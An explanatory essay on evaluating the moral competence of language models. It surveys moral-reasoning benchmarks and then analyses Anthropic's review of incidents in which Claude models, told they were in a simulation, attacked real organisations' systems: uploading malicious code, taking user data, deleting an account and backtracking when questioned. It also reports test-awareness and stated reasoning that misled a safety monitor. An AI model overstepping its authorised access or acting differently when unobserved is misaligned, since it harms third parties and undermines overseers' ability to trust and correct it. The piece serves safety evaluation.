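Haas, Bridgers and colleagues (2026), from Google DeepMind and several universities, distinguish moral performance from moral competence in *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*, published in Nature. Performance means producing morally appropriate answers, according to UAB Reporter (2026), the news site of one co-author's university. Competence means producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. A model with only moral performance is like a student who gets the right answer to a maths problem because their errors cancel out.

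Researchers don't all use the term this way. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, define moral competence as the ability to act in accordance with moral principles, which is a standard for conduct more than for reasons. Most existing tests check only whether a model's verdicts match people's, according to Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar in *Beyond Verdicts*. Haas and colleagues propose harder ones:

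- **New questions.** Models have probably read the standard dilemmas along with the commentary on them. One of the proposed replacements involves artificial insemination and a father who becomes his own half-brother.
- **The same question in different forms.** Some models have given opposite answers to identical questions depending on whether the format was multiple choice or open-ended.
- **One changed detail.** Lying to a spouse is more acceptable when it protects a surprise party, but no more acceptable on a Monday than on a Tuesday. A competent model should respond to the party and ignore the day.
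- **Different cultures.** Moral norms vary, so evaluators may need separate tests for different societies.

Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, changed details in 302 dilemmas and tested 22 models on them. They spelled out the benefits of breaking a moral rule, described the victims' suffering vividly, or replaced strangers with family. Most of these changes made models 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to break the rule. Spelling out the benefits had the largest effect on most models, whereas family mattered most to the 132 people surveyed.

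Models that agreed with people's verdicts also did not necessarily respond to the changes as people did. Of six models that Sauter and Schirmer list, the one that agreed with people least often (35% of the time) had the most human-like response to suffering, with a correlation of 0.61. The human survey covered only 20 dilemmas, so correlations below about 0.45 could easily be due to chance. A model that matches people is not necessarily right, because vivid wording can sway people without giving them a better reason.

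### 23,018 criteria for moral reasoning

*MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) scores the reasoning itself. Fifty-three experts in moral philosophy wrote criteria for 1,000 dilemmas in which a model either advises someone or acts on its own. Each dilemma has at least 20 criteria, such as naming a person the decision affects or explaining how two duties conflict. The experts weighted each criterion from −3 (critically detrimental) to 3 (critically important), and a second expert reviewed the list. An LLM judge then decides which criteria a model's reasoning meets. Scores range from 0, for meeting every detrimental criterion and no desirable one, to 100, for the reverse.

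The criteria are meant to reward good reasoning whichever option it supports. To check this, Chiu and colleagues had experts write high-quality arguments for opposite conclusions in 30 cases. The two sets averaged 0.53 and 0.55, where 1 is perfect, so the criteria did not noticeably favour either side. Even a good 500-word argument by an expert misses many of the criteria, so a low score is weaker evidence that a model reasons badly.

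Across 14 models, the reasoning met 81% of the criteria about avoiding harmful advice but only 48% of those about weighing considerations logically. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning missed the risk that relying on an AI chess tutor would weaken students' independent thinking and so hurt their tournament results.

Scores had almost no correlation with results on popular tests of mathematics, coding and general ability (−0.245 to 0.216). Chiu and colleagues conclude that those tests cannot predict moral reasoning. But with only 14 models, the true correlation could be as high as about 0.67. Smaller models often beat larger ones from the same company, possibly because they wrote out more of their reasoning and so met more criteria. When the researchers corrected for length, the largest model came first in four of the five families.

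In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) blame the criteria for much of the models' apparent weakness. They found that 44% of the criteria they checked broke MoReBench's own rule against being too specific. After they had these rewritten, the average score of 13 models' final answers rose from 70.9 to 89.3. Models also did well at writing criteria themselves, with the leading ones covering 84% to 89% of the human experts' points.

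The complaint about over-specific criteria is fair, but the new scores are not clear evidence of skill. Two language models rewrote the criteria, and looser criteria are easier for any answer to meet. Gemma 3 4B, a very small model, scored 89.0 on the new version, while the far larger GPT-5.4 scored 89.9. A test on which they score almost the same may measure little more than the ability to list considerations. Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that such criteria cannot establish whether a recommendation follows from the reasons given for it. An evaluator would have to change a reason and see whether the recommendation changes.

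### What the models had reason to believe

Anthropic did this after four incidents in which its Claude models got into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models were told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic first reported the incidents in July 2026, describing the task as breaking into a practice system to find a hidden piece of information. In September it published a longer review, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026), which examined three of the incidents in depth.

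| Model | What it wrote about its targets | What it had reason to notice | What stopped it in replays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | They were simulated | Many signs of the real internet | A plain statement that the system was real |
| Internal research model | They were simulated | Mixed signs, mostly of the real internet | A statement in its own reasoning that the target was real |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | They were real but part of the exercise | Nobody had given permission to attack a real company | An explicit ban on access |

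To find out what the evidence supported, Anthropic showed it piece by piece to separate copies of Mythos 5 and the internal research model, without the rest of the record. Copies of Mythos 5 judged that 79% of the pieces came from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly said so in response to only 1%. The figures were 66% and 31% for the internal research model, which had spent a long time testing whether its surroundings were real. This method also limits hindsight bias, because the copies judged from the evidence alone, whereas the reviewers knew the outcome.

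The comparison probably exaggerates the models' bias. The copies answered a direct question, while the lower figures count unprompted remarks. The copies also lacked the instructions' promise of a simulation, which was a legitimate reason to believe in one. A careful model could have started out 95% sure that the promise was true. But if each new sign is three times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation, three independent signs should reduce that confidence to 41%, and Mythos 5 saw far more than three.

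### Why Anthropic called the conduct reckless

Anthropic defines "recklessness" as a willingness to keep pursuing a task even when doing so could cause harm. This definition depends on the risk a model takes, so the conduct would have been reckless even if every target had turned out to be fake.

Mythos 5 wrote that uploading its malicious software package to the real public repository would be wrong, then decided that the repository was probably simulated. When the reviewers paused a replay near that point and asked how likely the target was to be real, it answered 5%. Even at 5%, stopping is the better choice if attacking a real system would be more than 19 times as bad as completing the exercise would be good (0.95 ÷ 0.05). When the reviewers asked why it was continuing despite a possible risk, it withdrew its earlier admission 56% of the time and stopped or scaled back only 7% of the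 time. Anthropic also called the model's assessment negligent because the model never systematically tested whether its surroundings were real.

Anthropic did not rank the incidents by the amount of damage. Opus 4.7 downloaded real users' data and deleted an account. Mythos 5's package reached 15 systems, all apparently belonging to security firms that install new packages in isolation to check them, although it did get into one firm's database. Anthropic was still more worried about Mythos 5, because Opus 4.7 seemed to believe it had permission and mostly held back in replays that made clear it did not. Anthropic was least worried about the fourth model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, partly because it had repeatedly tried to abandon the task and could not.

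Anthropic also changed its verdict, though the harm was the same. In July it treated the incidents as closer to operational failures, largely because the models had written that their targets were simulated. In September it said it should not have relied so heavily on what the models wrote.

### Lucky escapes

Near misses are hard to judge because nothing terrible happens. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley (2008) asked people to evaluate the manager of a space mission. The manager's decisions were always the same, but people gave lower ratings when the mission failed. When luck prevented a failure, they rated the manager about the same as when the mission succeeded. Dillon and Tinsley also found that people who knew of earlier near misses then took greater risks.

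The internal research model had this kind of luck when it recognised the name of a real company and stopped. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* quotes a July passage in which Anthropic described stopping unprompted as the behaviour it most wanted to see. But when the reviewers replayed the record from that moment, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If every further ten actions brought an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, the model would have needed about 120 actions to have an even chance of stopping, and if the chances were not independent, it might never have stopped.

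An incident report should therefore cover what prevented further harm and how reliably it would do so again, even when the incident did little harm. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported two such incidents, in which attackers stole a key to some public models and later probed its systems. Although the consequences were limited, METR classed both events as near misses and spent more on security.

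Anthropic searched about 481 million records for similar incidents, but the first stage of the search looked for signs of internet access. It could therefore have missed a model that ignored warning signs in a properly sealed exercise, where it would have harmed nobody. The difference between that model and Mythos 5 would be partly moral luck. A separate check of Mythos 5's training found that in about 0.025% of episodes, the model acted recklessly or dishonestly and excused this on the grounds that its surroundings were simulated, which was true in training.

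### Outside checks

Anthropic was judging its own product, and it relied heavily on language models to classify the results. The review does contain damaging admissions. Anthropic left some safety training out of the final version of Mythos 5, partly because employees found that version more usable, and it now considers this a mistake. But it also reported that its newer models behave better, a conclusion that serves its commercial interests. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1.

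Anthropic signed an agreement giving METR wide access to investigate the four incidents, initially for eight weeks. METR has separately reviewed part of Anthropic's August risk report. For that review, METR saw only the report itself, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*).

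The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) provides a more independent check because it discovered another incident in its own tests. In nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI and Anthropic both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested. But XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that they disagree about whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because they recognise tests. The distinction between competence and performance applies here too, since a model that behaves well only because it suspects a test may behave differently when it doesn't.

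### When the stated reason is not the cause

The main weakness of judging a model by its reasons is that the reasons it states may not be what caused its actions. Training that rewards or penalises written reasoning can make this worse. Anthropic measured the problem by replaying the moment when Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan. Adding evidence that the system was real raised the share of replays in which the model wrote that it might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the model went ahead with the plan in about 45% of replays either way. If its belief that it was in a simulation had been driving its actions, weakening that belief should have made it stop more often.

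The belief did have some effect, however. When the reviewers added a line stating that the system was on the public internet, Mythos 5 never uploaded the package by its original route, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to upload it.

The model's own recent activity also influenced its behavior but was not mentioned in its output. A reminder to stay within the exercise made it stop 90% of the time if the reminder came right before its next action, but only 40% of the time if it came three turns earlier.

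Misleading reasons can also make a monitor miss problems. One of Anthropic's monitoring systems flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, and about 50% when Anthropic removed the reasoning. But the monitor flagged a problem with the internal research model only because that model had written about the harm it was causing. Running the monitor both with and without the reasoning would have caught both incidents.
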